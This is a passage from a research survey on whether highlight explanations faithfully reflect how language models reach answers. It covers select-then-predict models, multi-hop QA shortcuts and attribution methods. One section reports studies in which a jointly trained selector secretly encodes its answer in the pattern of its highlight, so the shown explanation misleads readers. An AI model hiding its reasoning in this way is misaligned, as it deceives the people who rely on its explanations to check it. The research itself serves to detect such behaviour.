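Explanations written without knowledge of the answer are a fairer test of what free text can add. Rajani and colleagues trained a language model to write such explanations, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. But on the harder five-choice version, the same approach scored 55.7% on the test set, slightly below the 56.7% for BERT without explanations.

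The choice of which words to highlight hinted at the answer. Adding the highlighted words to the question raised accuracy from 63.8% to 70.0%, although the question already contained all of them. The only new information was which words a person had picked, and that person knew the correct answer.

Results from models that choose their own highlights are less consistent. On the five-choice version, DeYoung and colleagues found that a model reading the whole question was right 48.7% of the time. Their jointly trained select-then-predict model scored 47.7% when trained on human highlights and 47.6% when trained without them. In the second case, its selections had no overlap with the human ones, so it wasn't relying on the words people had marked. Their separately trained pair of BERT models scored only 34.4%.

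*UNIREX* (2021) reports even lower accuracy on CoS-E, with 24.81% for FRESH and 21.77% for A2R, another select-then-predict model, when guessing gives 20%. *REFER* (2023) reprints these results beside 63.56% for a model that answers from the whole question and gets its highlights from integrated gradients. FRESH and A2R had perfect sufficiency scores of 0.000 even though their answers were barely better than guesses. Their predictors see only the highlight, so removing the rest of the question cannot lower their confidence.

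All these figures come from small BERT-era models. Current models encode much more knowledge, so they should be able to answer many of these questions from fewer words. The highlights would be just as incomplete, but they would more often be sufficient for the model to reach its answer.

The comprehensiveness scores that DeYoung and colleagues report come closer to testing faithfulness. The comparison to look at is between the token order chosen by LIME and a random order, for the same model:

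| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| CoS-E | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On CoS-E and e-SNLI, removing the words LIME ranked highest damaged the model's prediction much more than removing random words did. This advantage in comprehensiveness was larger on both datasets than on film reviews. If unstated steps made highlights unfaithful, LIME should have had little advantage over a random order. Its advantage in sufficiency was smaller than on film reviews, which fits the idea that a few words from a reasoning task are often not enough to answer from. The models differed between datasets and the inputs varied greatly in length, so the sizes of the gaps are only a rough guide, and the usual doubts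 about deleting words apply to every score.

On CoS-E, LIME also matched human highlights slightly less well than a random order did (an AUPRC of 0.544 against 0.594), although it had the best comprehensiveness score of the methods tested.

### Answers hidden in the highlight

Select-then-predict models may not avoid these doubts, because the selector can compute an answer before it marks anything. Jacovi and Goldberg described two ways the resulting highlight can mislead.

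The first is what they call a Trojan explanation, in which the highlight carries information in a way readers wouldn't expect. The selector encodes the answer in the pattern of the highlight, and the predictor decodes it. In the Harbour Clock example, a selector could mark one word for "Portugal" and two for "Norway", and the predictor would only need to count them. The predictor would use only the highlight, but the highlighted words wouldn't explain the answer.

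Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlight patterns carry such information by training a classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without any of the words. For Lei and colleagues' system, the classifier was right 69.11% of the time on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41.4% on news articles with four possible topics. On clinical-trial articles, it did about as well as guessing (33.45% against 33.33%). For FRESH, whose parts are trained separately, it was right only 54.23% of the time on film reviews.

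They also tried to predict decisions from the highlight's length and the number of capital letters and punctuation marks in it. On film reviews, the predictions were correct 57.83% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system, compared with 51.22% when they took the same counts from the full text.

These results show that the patterns contain information about the decision but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, not that the predictor uses it. The patterns could correlate with the decision for another reason, for example if the verdict tends to appear in a different place in negative reviews than in positive ones.

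The human highlights in e-SNLI partly reveal the label. Annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence for entailments and contradictions, but could not mark any there for neutral pairs. If they followed these rules, an unmarked first sentence always means "neutral". A classifier given only which sentences contain marks could identify every neutral pair and guess between the other two labels for the rest. If the three labels were equally common, it would be right two-thirds of the time. A selector trained to copy these highlights may therefore also learn to reveal the label through which sentences it marks.

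Jacovi and Goldberg's other case is the dominant selector. Here the predictor does use the marked words, but the selector has already determined the answer for a different reason. Their example is a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then marks "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same label. A reader sees a reasonable highlight and cannot discover the real reason. In the Harbour Clock example, the selector might choose "Portugal" because of the surname Reis, then mark "born in Porto".

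In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) tested for hidden decisions more directly, using FEVER, a dataset for classifying whether a document supports or refutes a claim. Without the claim, there is nothing to check the document against. Holvoet trained a BERT-based selector and predictor together and penalized the selector for marking any part of the claim.

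The resulting highlights contained none of the claim, but the predictor reached a test accuracy of 0.80 with highlights covering 10% of the input and 0.78 with 20%. A model trained on the documents alone reached 0.56, so the documents could not have supplied most of the information the predictor needed. The selector had seen the claim and was passing its own prediction to the predictor through its choice of highlight.

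Holvoet also gave the highlights to a predictor trained separately on full texts. Its accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for the jointly trained predictor on the same validation data. Fragmentary text, which the separate predictor had never seen in training, is a poor explanation for the gap on its own, because that predictor scored 0.84 on highlights of the same 10% length from a model trained without the penalty.

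The penalty pushed the selector toward this behaviour, but some models behaved this way without it. In several ordinary training runs, the selector marked only 2% to 4% of the claim, and the predictor still reached a test accuracy between 0.75 and 0.77. In other runs, it marked up to 94% of the claim. Runs of the same kind differed only in their random starting point.

### Why unstated steps make this more likely

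A selector can often pick out "tedious" as relevant in a film review before classifying the review as positive or negative. But for the Harbour Clock question, it has to identify the author before it can select the relevant birthplace. For "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", it first has to infer that the question is about dates. The selector may therefore do most of the reasoning needed to answer before it can choose what to mark.

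Joint training can also push the selector to send the predictor a hidden signal. A signal that gives away the answer adds little if the marked words are enough for the predictor, but it improves accuracy if they leave out something the predictor can't supply, and training will then reinforce it. This would apply, for example, if the selector had learned where Porto is but the predictor hadn't.

This is an argument, not a measured result. Jacovi and Goldberg's measurements do not compare tasks with and without unstated steps, and FEVER mostly tests finding evidence. The part of the argument most open to doubt is that a jointly trained pair can compensate for missing information in this way, and Holvoet's experiment does show that it can.

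### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg's repair changes the order of events. The predictor *m*ₚ first answers from the full input *x*. The selector then looks for a highlight *h* that leads the same predictor to the same answer:

> *ŷ* = *m*ₚ(*x*)
>
> choose *h* so that *m*ₚ(*h* ⊙ *x*) = *ŷ*

The last step is to verify that the two answers match. Since the predictor has already answered, the selector can't influence the decision or lower accuracy. The predictor must handle both full and partial texts, so Jacovi and Goldberg trained a BERT model on randomly masked inputs as well as complete ones.

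Many highlights can pass this check, and some of them are trivial. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a contrast. A user chooses an alternative answer and a highlight *h* that seems to support it. If the predictor does give the alternative answer from *h*, a search finds the smallest highlight that contains *h* and restores the original answer:

> *h*_c = the shortest highlight containing *h* such that *m*ₚ(*h*_c ⊙ *x*) = *m*ₚ(*x*)

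In one example, a model classified a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model correctly chose business. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline to the body of the story brought back the error.

The same procedure would distinguish the two Harbour Clock models. Suppose a user asks why the answer isn't Norway and marks "Jon Berg was born in Oslo". For the first-place model, adding "Porto" is enough to restore "Portugal", because the word comes before "Oslo" in the passage. For the link-following model, the words that identify the author and connect her to Porto must also be added.

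The repair is much weaker without the contrast. The verification step is a sufficiency test, and the two-sentence highlight passes it for both models. Passing guarantees that the marked text supports the model's answer, but not that the model used that text when it read the whole passage. If a model can answer from memory, even an empty highlight will pass. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim that the highlight contains everything the predictor considered. They illustrate the contrastive method with examples but do not measure how well it works.

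### Highlights as partial accounts

A highlight shows where in the input the evidence lay. Knowledge of geography was never in the input, so leaving it out of the highlight is not a mistake. On this view, a highlight on the first two sentences is faithful if the model relied on them and not on the sentence about Jon Berg. We can test this by changing each sentence and seeing whether the answer changes.

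This defence depends on what readers take a highlight to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg list several possibilities, including that the marked text supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, and that it includes all the information behind the decision. When the model has recalled a fact, a highlight can still be accurate if it means only that the text supports the decision, but it is false if it means that the text includes all the information. Anyone who shows highlights to users therefore has to make clear that they cover only the input.

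Partial accounts also help developers find errors. Suppose a model answers "Spain", and a faithful highlight marks the first two sentences of the passage. A developer can conclude that the model used the right sentences and made its error afterwards. The highlight would be the same whether the model recalled the wrong country for Porto or failed to connect the two sentences and guessed.

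## What do supporting sentences explain in multi-hop question answering?

Suppose the question about the Harbour Clock asked for the author's city of birth instead of the country. The answer, "Porto", would be in the passage, and the only unstated step would be the link through Ana Reis. Highlights should work well for questions like this because they can mark every fact the answer needs. Most HotpotQA questions have this form. The highlights in HotpotQA are whole sentences, called supporting facts.

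### Collecting the sentences

Yang and colleagues started with the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. When one article's opening paragraph links to another article, the subject of the linked article can often serve as a bridge entity. Crowd workers saw both opening paragraphs and wrote a question that needed information from each. About a quarter of the time, they instead wrote a question comparing two similar things, such as two basketball players. For both kinds of question, they then marked the sentences they had used to answer it.

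The workers had just designed the question around a particular route to the answer, and they marked the sentences they had used for it. One question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the band's album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs. The marked sentences identify Andrew Wood as Mother Love Bone's frontman, report his death days before the album was due, and describe him as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, "later of Mother Love Bone". A reader still has to infer that they all concern the same Wood, and that Malfunkshun was therefore his earlier band. The dataset lists the five sentences by number but doesn't indicate how they connect.

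Sometimes the highlighted sentences don't even contain the answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* notes that answers can come from article titles, which never count as supporting sentences.

People also agree less about which sentences a question needs than about its answer. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions and mark the sentences needed to answer it. The original worker's answer and sentences both matched the new ones exactly only 52.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing sentences may be more subjective than answering.

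### Scoring answers and sentences together

HotpotQA has separate scores for the answer and the sentences, and a joint score that multiplies their precision and recall. For each question,

> joint precision = answer precision × sentence precision
>
> joint recall = answer recall × sentence recall
>
> joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

If a model answers "Porto" but marks only "Ana Reis was born in Porto", its answer is perfect and its sentence precision is 1, but its sentence recall is 0.5, so its joint F1 is 0.67. Joint exact match is stricter and counts only cases where the answer and the set of sentences are both exactly right. The original baseline system reached an answer F1 of 58.3 out of 100 and a sentence F1 of 66.7, but a joint F1 of 40.9 and a joint exact match of 11.6%.

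A system can get a high joint score without using the supporting sentences to reach its answer, because the score measures only whether the answer and the chosen sentences are correct. The baseline learned to pick sentences and to answer at the same time, and its answering component still had access to the whole passage. A model could therefore answer by a shortcut and separately learn which sentences people tend to mark.

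Choosing the right supporting sentences can be a fairly weak sign that a system has reached the right answer. *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) reports that the system QFE got the answer exactly right on 53.7% of questions, the supporting sentences on 58.8%, and both on 35.4%. So QFE picked exactly the right sentences for 66% of the questions it answered correctly and about 51% of those it got wrong, though some of the wrong answers may have differed from the reference only in wording.

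### Answering with a single hop

A simple way to test whether a question requires two paragraphs is to give it to a model that can't combine them. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a BERT model that reads each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then keeps the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model's F1 was 67.1 on the validation set, compared with 69.8 on the test set for the best competing system they listed.

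One example question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was established to protect. A reader is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo from the reserve, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without first reading about the reserve.

People can take such shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions with a bridge entity. Those who saw all ten paragraphs reached an F1 of 87.4. Others saw nine paragraphs, without one of the two that the question was written to require, and still reached 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 of these questions by hand:

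| What the question requires | Share of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Both hops | 27% |
| One hop, because the distractors are too easy to rule out | 35% |
| One hop, because part of the question is enough to identify the answer | 26% |
| One hop, because the question never had two steps | 8% |
| Unclear, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of their sampled questions could be answered from one of the two paragraphs. Much of the gap probably comes from how each group judged the questions, since Min and colleagues also considered the other eight paragraphs and counted ruling out alternatives as a way to answer. Whether a question needs two hops therefore depends on what other text is provided. The Harbour Clock question needs both hops only because the sentence about Jon Berg mentions a second possible city.

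Comparison questions were harder to answer this way. The single-paragraph model did about as well as chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two authors was born first.

Harder distractors helped less than they first appeared to. When Min and colleagues replaced the eight distractors with paragraphs that their model was likely to choose by mistake, its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on such distractors, it recovered to 60.1, though the model still could not combine paragraphs.

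In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence, then picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It was right for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks for the head-office city of a hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. The sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without learning how the family and the company are related. Finding the right sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it, so 57.2% may overstate how many questions such a model could answer.

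On WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, the same method found the right sentence for 66.1% of questions. WikiHop is multiple-choice, and a model given only the question and the choices was right 59.7% of the time, while the best of three published systems that used the passages reached 64.8%. A highlighted sentence from a passage would be a false explanation of the first model's answers, because that model was never given the passages.

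For the other shortcuts, the reference highlight only partly matches the text the model used. A model that finds "pygmy chimpanzee" by looking for an animal relies on one paragraph, but the reference highlight also includes the paragraph about the reserve. As the model gets better at marking what the crowd workers marked, its highlight will become a less accurate account of how it found the answer.

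Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, used a model to split HotpotQA questions into their steps. For the Harbour Clock question, these would be "Who wrote The Harbour Clock?" and "In which city was Ana Reis born?" Several leading systems got many of the sub-questions wrong even when they had answered the whole question correctly. We would expect this from systems that skip steps, but it is weaker evidence than the single-hop tests, because a system trained on long questions may do badly on short ones and an automatic splitter can produce poor sub-questions.

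### Keeping the facts apart

The single-hop studies show that some models can answer without connecting the facts, but they don't show how much a model that reads the whole input relies on connecting them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test of this reliance that works on any model. They call answering without connecting the facts "disconnected reasoning".

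In their example, the question is which country gained independence in the year the Cold War started. A model can connect the facts by finding the year, 1947, and using it to select the sentence about India. It can also skip that connection and look separately for a sentence about the Cold War and one about a country becoming independent. If there is only one of each, this second method still gives the right answer and marks the right sentences.

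For a question *Q* with passage *C* and two supporting facts *f*₁ and *f*₂, the test runs the model *M* twice, with a different fact missing each time:

> *a*₁ = *M*(*Q*, *C* without *f*₂)
>
> *a*₂ = *M*(*Q*, *C* without *f*₁)

It keeps whichever answer the model is more confident in. If that answer is right, the model can answer the question correctly without seeing the two facts together. To test the choice of sentences, Trivedi and colleagues pool the supporting sentences the model marks in the two runs and compare them with the reference set.

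A model might answer the Harbour Clock question with the first city in the passage. Without the sentence about the author, it would answer "Porto" with a confidence of, say, 0.8, and without the sentence about Porto, it would answer "Oslo" with a confidence of 0.6. The test keeps "Porto", the more confident answer, and correctly identifies disconnected reasoning. The model might also mark the author sentence in one run and the Porto sentence in the other. Pooling these marks would produce a perfect highlight even though the model never related the two sentences.

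When there are more than two supporting facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups, and success with any one division is enough. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* facts, so the five sentences in the Mother Love Bone example would give 15 divisions.

XLNet, then a recent large model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues attributed only 17.5 points of this to combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler model. Most of XLNet's apparent improvement over the simpler model therefore came from being better at answering questions without combining facts.

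The 17.5 points are best read as the part of XLNet's score that *required* connecting the two facts. Given both facts, XLNet may sometimes have connected them even when it could have answered without doing so. The test can also miss bad reasoning, since a model may need both facts and still combine them in a way that makes no sense. Trivedi and colleagues present the test as a check for one kind of failure.

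They also used the idea to make the dataset harder to solve with shortcuts. They added copies of each question with supporting facts missing, and gave a model credit only if it also identified these copies as unanswerable. A model that ignores the connection between the facts doesn't detect that part of it is missing. This change reduced the F1 achievable through disconnected reasoning by 19 points.

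### Harder questions and newer models

Later datasets were harder to solve with shortcuts. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, on which a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower than on HotpotQA. In 2022, Trivedi and the same three co-authors published MuSiQue, whose questions they composed from single-hop questions. We could build the Harbour Clock question the same way, by starting with "In which city was Ana Reis born?" and replacing her name with "the author of The Harbour Clock".

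Composition ensures that a question has a two-step route, but it can't by itself rule out a shorter one. Whether a shorter route exists depends on the paragraphs supplied with the question, as the bonobo example shows. MuSiQue is harder than HotpotQA. Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, report that a system trained on labeled sentences had an answer F1 of 80.8 on HotpotQA and 52.3 on MuSiQue, while its sentence F1 fell less, from 87.4 to 75.2. But it isn't clear from these scores how much of the difficulty comes from blocking shortcuts, since longer chains of facts would also lower them.

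All the shortcut results above come from models from 2019 and 2020, which are tiny by current standards. The finding that HotpotQA permits shortcuts still holds because the shortcuts are in the questions and paragraphs, and people could use them too. The 17.5 points apply only to XLNet, and a current model might connect facts far more often.

Current models may also have learned the Wikipedia facts that HotpotQA uses during training, which makes the test results harder to interpret. Suppose a model learned in training that Ana Reis wrote The Harbour Clock. If the author sentence is missing, the model could still answer correctly by combining that fact with her birthplace from the passage. The test for disconnected reasoning would count this against the model, although it followed both steps.

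A more recent result shows that a model's answers can still improve while its choice of supporting sentences gets worse. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a system that improves a language model's instructions using lessons from earlier attempts, and tests it on HotpotQA with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In an early version, the lessons covered only how to find the answer, and answer F1 rose while supporting-sentence F1 fell. The developers then rewrote the prompt to require lessons about both, and to state that a better answer with worse sentences was "NOT a net win". If the model had been deriving its answers from the sentences it cited, we might have expected the two scores to rise together.

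### Finding the sentences without labels

Systems trained on human-marked sentences learn to imitate the people who marked them. Another approach trains a system only on answers and lets it learn which sentences help. In *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020), a BERT model answers each question separately from each sentence of the document. The model's most confident answer becomes the final answer, and the sentence it came from becomes the highlight.

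During training, each sentence *i* has a confidence *c*ᵢ and a loss *l*ᵢ, which is large when the answer from that sentence is wrong. The training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses:

> total loss = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ/*τ*)

The constant *τ* controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the sentences the model is most confident about. Because the weights add up to 1, the model can't give every sentence zero weight. It can reduce the total only by becoming more confident about sentences that lead to the right answer and less confident about the others.

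This design avoids the hidden selector described earlier, because no part of the system reads the whole document. The answer comes from the marked sentence, though Glockner and colleagues point out that it may depend on only some of that sentence's words.

Their results without sentence labels varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, BERT on full text (%) | Accuracy, one sentence at a time (%) | Sentence F1 |
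| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 79.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.7 | 66.8 | 21.4 |
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 60.6 | 40.4 |

In FEVER, one sentence is usually enough to support or refute a claim. Film reviews often praise one thing and criticize another, so one sentence can't establish the overall verdict. MultiRC's questions were all intended to need at least two sentences, yet reading sentences one at a time lowered accuracy by less than a point.

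Glockner and colleagues also built a version that could choose pairs of sentences, but it almost never did so without labels. Even when they trained it on labeled sentences, it gave both the right answer and a full set of reference sentences only 7.1% of the time. They attribute this partly to the crude way the model combined two sentences, so it isn't clear evidence that pairs were useless.

Better evidence comes from comparing the one-sentence models with an ordinary BERT that was given the whole passage. Glockner and colleagues grouped the MultiRC test questions by how many of three one-sentence models got them right. The ordinary BERT had an F1 of 93.3 on the 2,314 questions that all three got right, and 11.8 on the 641 that none got right. BERT could have combined sentences, but it succeeded and failed on much the same questions as models that couldn't. A simple classifier that used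 only word overlap between one sentence and the question and answer showed a similar pattern. For many of these questions, a one-sentence highlight may therefore describe what BERT did more accurately than the human highlight does.

The method misses anything whose meaning depends on other sentences. If the Harbour Clock passage contained "She was born in Porto", a model given only that sentence couldn't identify who "she" was.

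HUG, the system that Zhao and colleagues introduce in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, treats the highlight as a set of sentences. It first scores sets of documents, then sets of sentences within the chosen documents, and finally generates an answer from the question and the selected sentences. With *x* for the question, *d* for the set of documents, *z* for the selected sentences and *y* for the answer, the model is

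> *p*(*d*, *z*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*d* | *x*) × Πᵢ *p*(*z*ᵢ | *d*ᵢ, *x*) × *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the part of the highlight that comes from document *d*ᵢ. Training uses only the correct answers. For each question, it covers many promising sets of sentences and makes the model more likely to choose those from which it can generate the right answer.

The table compares HUG with RAG and SAE. RAG also trains without sentence labels but retrieves each piece of text separately, while SAE trains on labeled sentences. The smaller of the two HUG models is the fair comparison with RAG.

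| System | HotpotQA sentence F1 | HotpotQA answer F1 | MuSiQue sentence F1 | MuSiQue answer F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAG, small | 49.0 | 62.8 | 32.0 | 24.2 |
| HUG, small | 67.1 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 25.1 |
| HUG, large | 72.5 | 73.5 | 44.4 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 87.4 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 52.3 |

On HotpotQA, scoring sentences as a set is much better at finding the supporting ones. The method helps least on MuSiQue, which has the hardest questions, improving on RAG by only about two points.

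Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of HUG that chose each document independently of the others. One question was which two rivers meet at the town where Copsi went to live when he became earl of Northumbria. The independent version chose a document about the publisher Two Rivers Press, because the publisher's name matched words in the question. The full version chose the document about York, which is relevant only if you know from the first document that Copsi went there.

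On questions with a bridge entity, choosing documents independently lowered supporting-sentence F1 from 71.0 to 55.2, but answer F1 only from 75.7 to 71.6. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the independent version often reached its answers by wrong reasoning. The shortcut studies found the same gap between answers and evidence. On comparison questions, where each document contributes separately, the two versions found the supporting sentences about equally well.

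HUG's highlight still doesn't order or link its sentences. Even if it contains both Harbour Clock sentences, it doesn't show whether the answer generator connected them through Ana Reis or just picked out the only city they mention. HUG could also carry a hidden signal again, because the sentence selector reads whole documents and is trained together with the answer generator. Zhao and colleagues scored the selected sentences by their agreement with human highlights, a measure that can't detect such a signal.

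HUG can also learn to select supporting sentences poorly when it doesn't need them to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues found that common sense was enough to answer many MultiRC questions. When they replaced HUG's answer generator with a classifier, sentence F1 on MultiRC fell from 48.4 to 20.0. They suggest that the classifier could guess answers without the documents, so training would do little to improve sentence selection.

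### When every fact is in the prompt

Guessing from common sense is much harder in ProsQA, a synthetic dataset about made-up categories. A short question in its style might be whether Bob is a shumpus or a lempus, given that Bob is a yerpus, every yerpus is a zumpus, and every zumpus is a shumpus, along with some irrelevant facts. The prompt contains every fact needed, and a model can't have learned elsewhere what a yerpus is. The prompt leaves out only the order in which to use the facts and how to combine them.

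This is close to the best case for a highlight. The three relevant sentences fully justify the answer, and a reader can work out their order because each sentence starts with the category that ended the one before.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, tested which prompt tokens receive attribution on such questions. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Aswal and Hudelot adapted integrated gradients to score these tokens at different layers and steps. To isolate what favoured the correct answer, they subtracted each token's score for the wrong option from its score for the correct one.

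A model with 355 million parameters, trained on ProsQA, chose the correct option on 286 of 500 test questions and the wrong one on 69. The other 145, where it named the wrong subject or a category that wasn't among the options, were excluded.

When the model answered correctly, the facts on the correct path received a share of the positive attribution 15 percentage points higher than their share of the tokens. For randomly chosen facts, the share of attribution averaged 2 points lower than the share of tokens. Attribution also tended to increase along the path, from the first fact about the subject to the one that gave the answer.

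When the model answered incorrectly, the correct path still stood out by 13.8 points, almost as much as when it answered correctly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the errors come from how the model used the facts, not from where it looked.

The model also wrote out a chain of facts before its answer. When the answer was wrong, the facts it cited received significantly more attribution than the other facts in the prompt. The cited facts often overlapped with the correct ones, so this doesn't by itself show that attribution reflects the model's mistaken reasoning. In the 42 failures where Aswal and Hudelot could separate the two sets of facts, attribution didn't differ significantly between them (p = 0.52), though with so few cases the test could have missed a real difference. They also treat the scores as hypotheses that still need to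 be tested by directly changing the model's internal states, and their results come from one small model.

If the pattern holds, a highlight can mark the right facts and look much the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong. A careful reader could still use it to check the answer. If the model answers "lempus" and the highlight marks the three facts about Bob, the reader can work through them and see that the answer should be "shumpus". But the reader couldn't tell from the highlight whether the model had missed a link, combined the facts incorrectly or been influenced by an irrelevant one.

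## How can one tell which step a model supplied from memory?

A ProsQA prompt contains every fact the model needs, but for the original Harbour Clock question, the model has to supply the country from memory. If it had learned about Ana Reis in training, it might not use the passage at all.

A highlight can't contain a recalled fact, but it might show that the model recalled something. If a model ignores the passage, a good attribution method should give the passage's words little importance. The alternative is to look inside the model for the recalled fact.

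### Passages that contradict the model

We can check whether highlights reveal the source of an answer only if we already know the source. To create cases where the source is known, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, first asked each model a question without a passage to see what it answered from memory. They then supplied a passage with a different answer and kept the question only if the two answers really conflicted.

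In one example, the question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The answer from memory is Newport, but a fabricated passage places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage. It probably relied on memory if it answers "Newport", though it could also have taken that answer from the passage, which describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales".

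The study has four conditions:

| Condition | What the model reads | Answers in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting | One passage about the club | Ankara |
| Irrelevant | One passage about World Wrestling Entertainment | Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | Two passages about the club | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | The irrelevant passage, then a conflicting one | Santiago, Ankara |

Sun and colleagues ran these conditions on questions from four datasets, with passages in the longest dataset about 19 times as long as those in the shortest. They tested five models, ranging from GPT2-XL (2019) to Qwen2.5-7B, all small by current standards. For each answer, they produced highlights with token ablation, integrated gradients, attention weights and a new method called MechLight.

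### From an attention head to a highlight

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights and adds a vector to the representation that the layers build up. MechLight finds the head that did most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer and uses that head's attention weights as the highlight.

To find the head, MechLight takes the vector *r* that each head adds at the position where the model produces its answer. Multiplying *r* by the model's output weights for a word, *W*, gives the amount that the head directly adds to that word's score. The head's preference for the passage is the difference between the two candidate answers:

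> preference = *W*(Ankara) · *r* − *W*(Newport) · *r*

Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the score for "Ankara" and 0.5 to the score for "Newport", so its preference is 1.5. Another head adds 0.2 and 1.7, so its preference is −1.5. If no other head has a stronger preference, MechLight highlights the words the first head attended to when the model answers "Ankara", and the words the second head attended to when it answers "Newport".

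The calculation is quick, but it doesn't account for later layers that may cancel a head's contribution. It also relies on attention weights, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge these don't guarantee that information flowed from the highlighted words. And it needs both candidate answers in advance, which someone with an ordinary question may not have.

Using MechLight to detect the source of an answer is also somewhat circular. The choice of head depends on whether the model gave the passage's answer or its own, so the two kinds of answer get highlights from different heads. Part of MechLight's success at telling them apart may come from that choice rather than from the words it marks.

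### Can highlights tell passage from memory?

If a highlight reveals the source, words from the passage should rank higher when the model used the passage than when it didn't. Sun and colleagues looked at the five most important tokens for each answer and compared the average rank of those from the passage:

> margin = average rank when answering from memory − average rank when answering from the passage

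Rank 1 is the most important, so a positive margin means that a method correctly ranked passage words as more important for passage answers than for memory answers. If passage words had an average rank of 3.5 for memory answers and 2 for passage answers, the margin would be 1.5. Most of the actual margins were positive but small. MechLight's margins were the most consistently positive, while ablation's varied widely between models and datasets. The margins for integrated gradients and attention were close to zero and often negative.

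The study also measured simulatability, with a statistical procedure in place of human observers. The procedure takes the five highest importance scores in the passage, without the words they belong to, and uses them to predict whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. With *Y* for the source, *X* for the scores and *H* for entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty,

> share of uncertainty removed = [*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)] / *H*(*Y*)

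A separate measure covers only the cases where the model copied its answer from the passage. It is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the copied word, so it is 1 if "Ankara" always comes first and 0.25 if it always comes fourth. These are the results for a single conflicting passage:

| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Score for finding the copied word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
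| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention weights | About 9% | 0.147 |

Even the best result, 19.8%, leaves most of the uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues report it for only half of the combinations of model and dataset. If the two sources were equally common and the scores equally informative in every case, an observer would guess the source correctly 50% of the time without scores, about 76% with ablation scores, and just over two-thirds of the time with integrated gradients or attention.

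The percentages may not be reliable. The paper describes estimating them from each case's five nearest neighbours. With so few neighbours, even random scores would appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty if the sources were equally common. The figures for integrated gradients and attention are lower than that, which suggests that the calculation differed from the description. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable, because a second measure that penalizes overfitting showed a similar pattern.

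Integrated gradients is quite good at finding the copied word but poor at detecting whether the model copied anything. Its near-zero margins suggest that passage words rank about as high when the model answers from memory as when it answers from the passage. So if it highlights "Porto" in the Harbour Clock passage, that is weak evidence that the model needed the passage.

All four methods were better at detecting the source when the passage was irrelevant, and in that case MechLight did better than ablation. But a user would most want to know whether the model had used the passage when it was relevant.

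### Good deletion scores, poor detection

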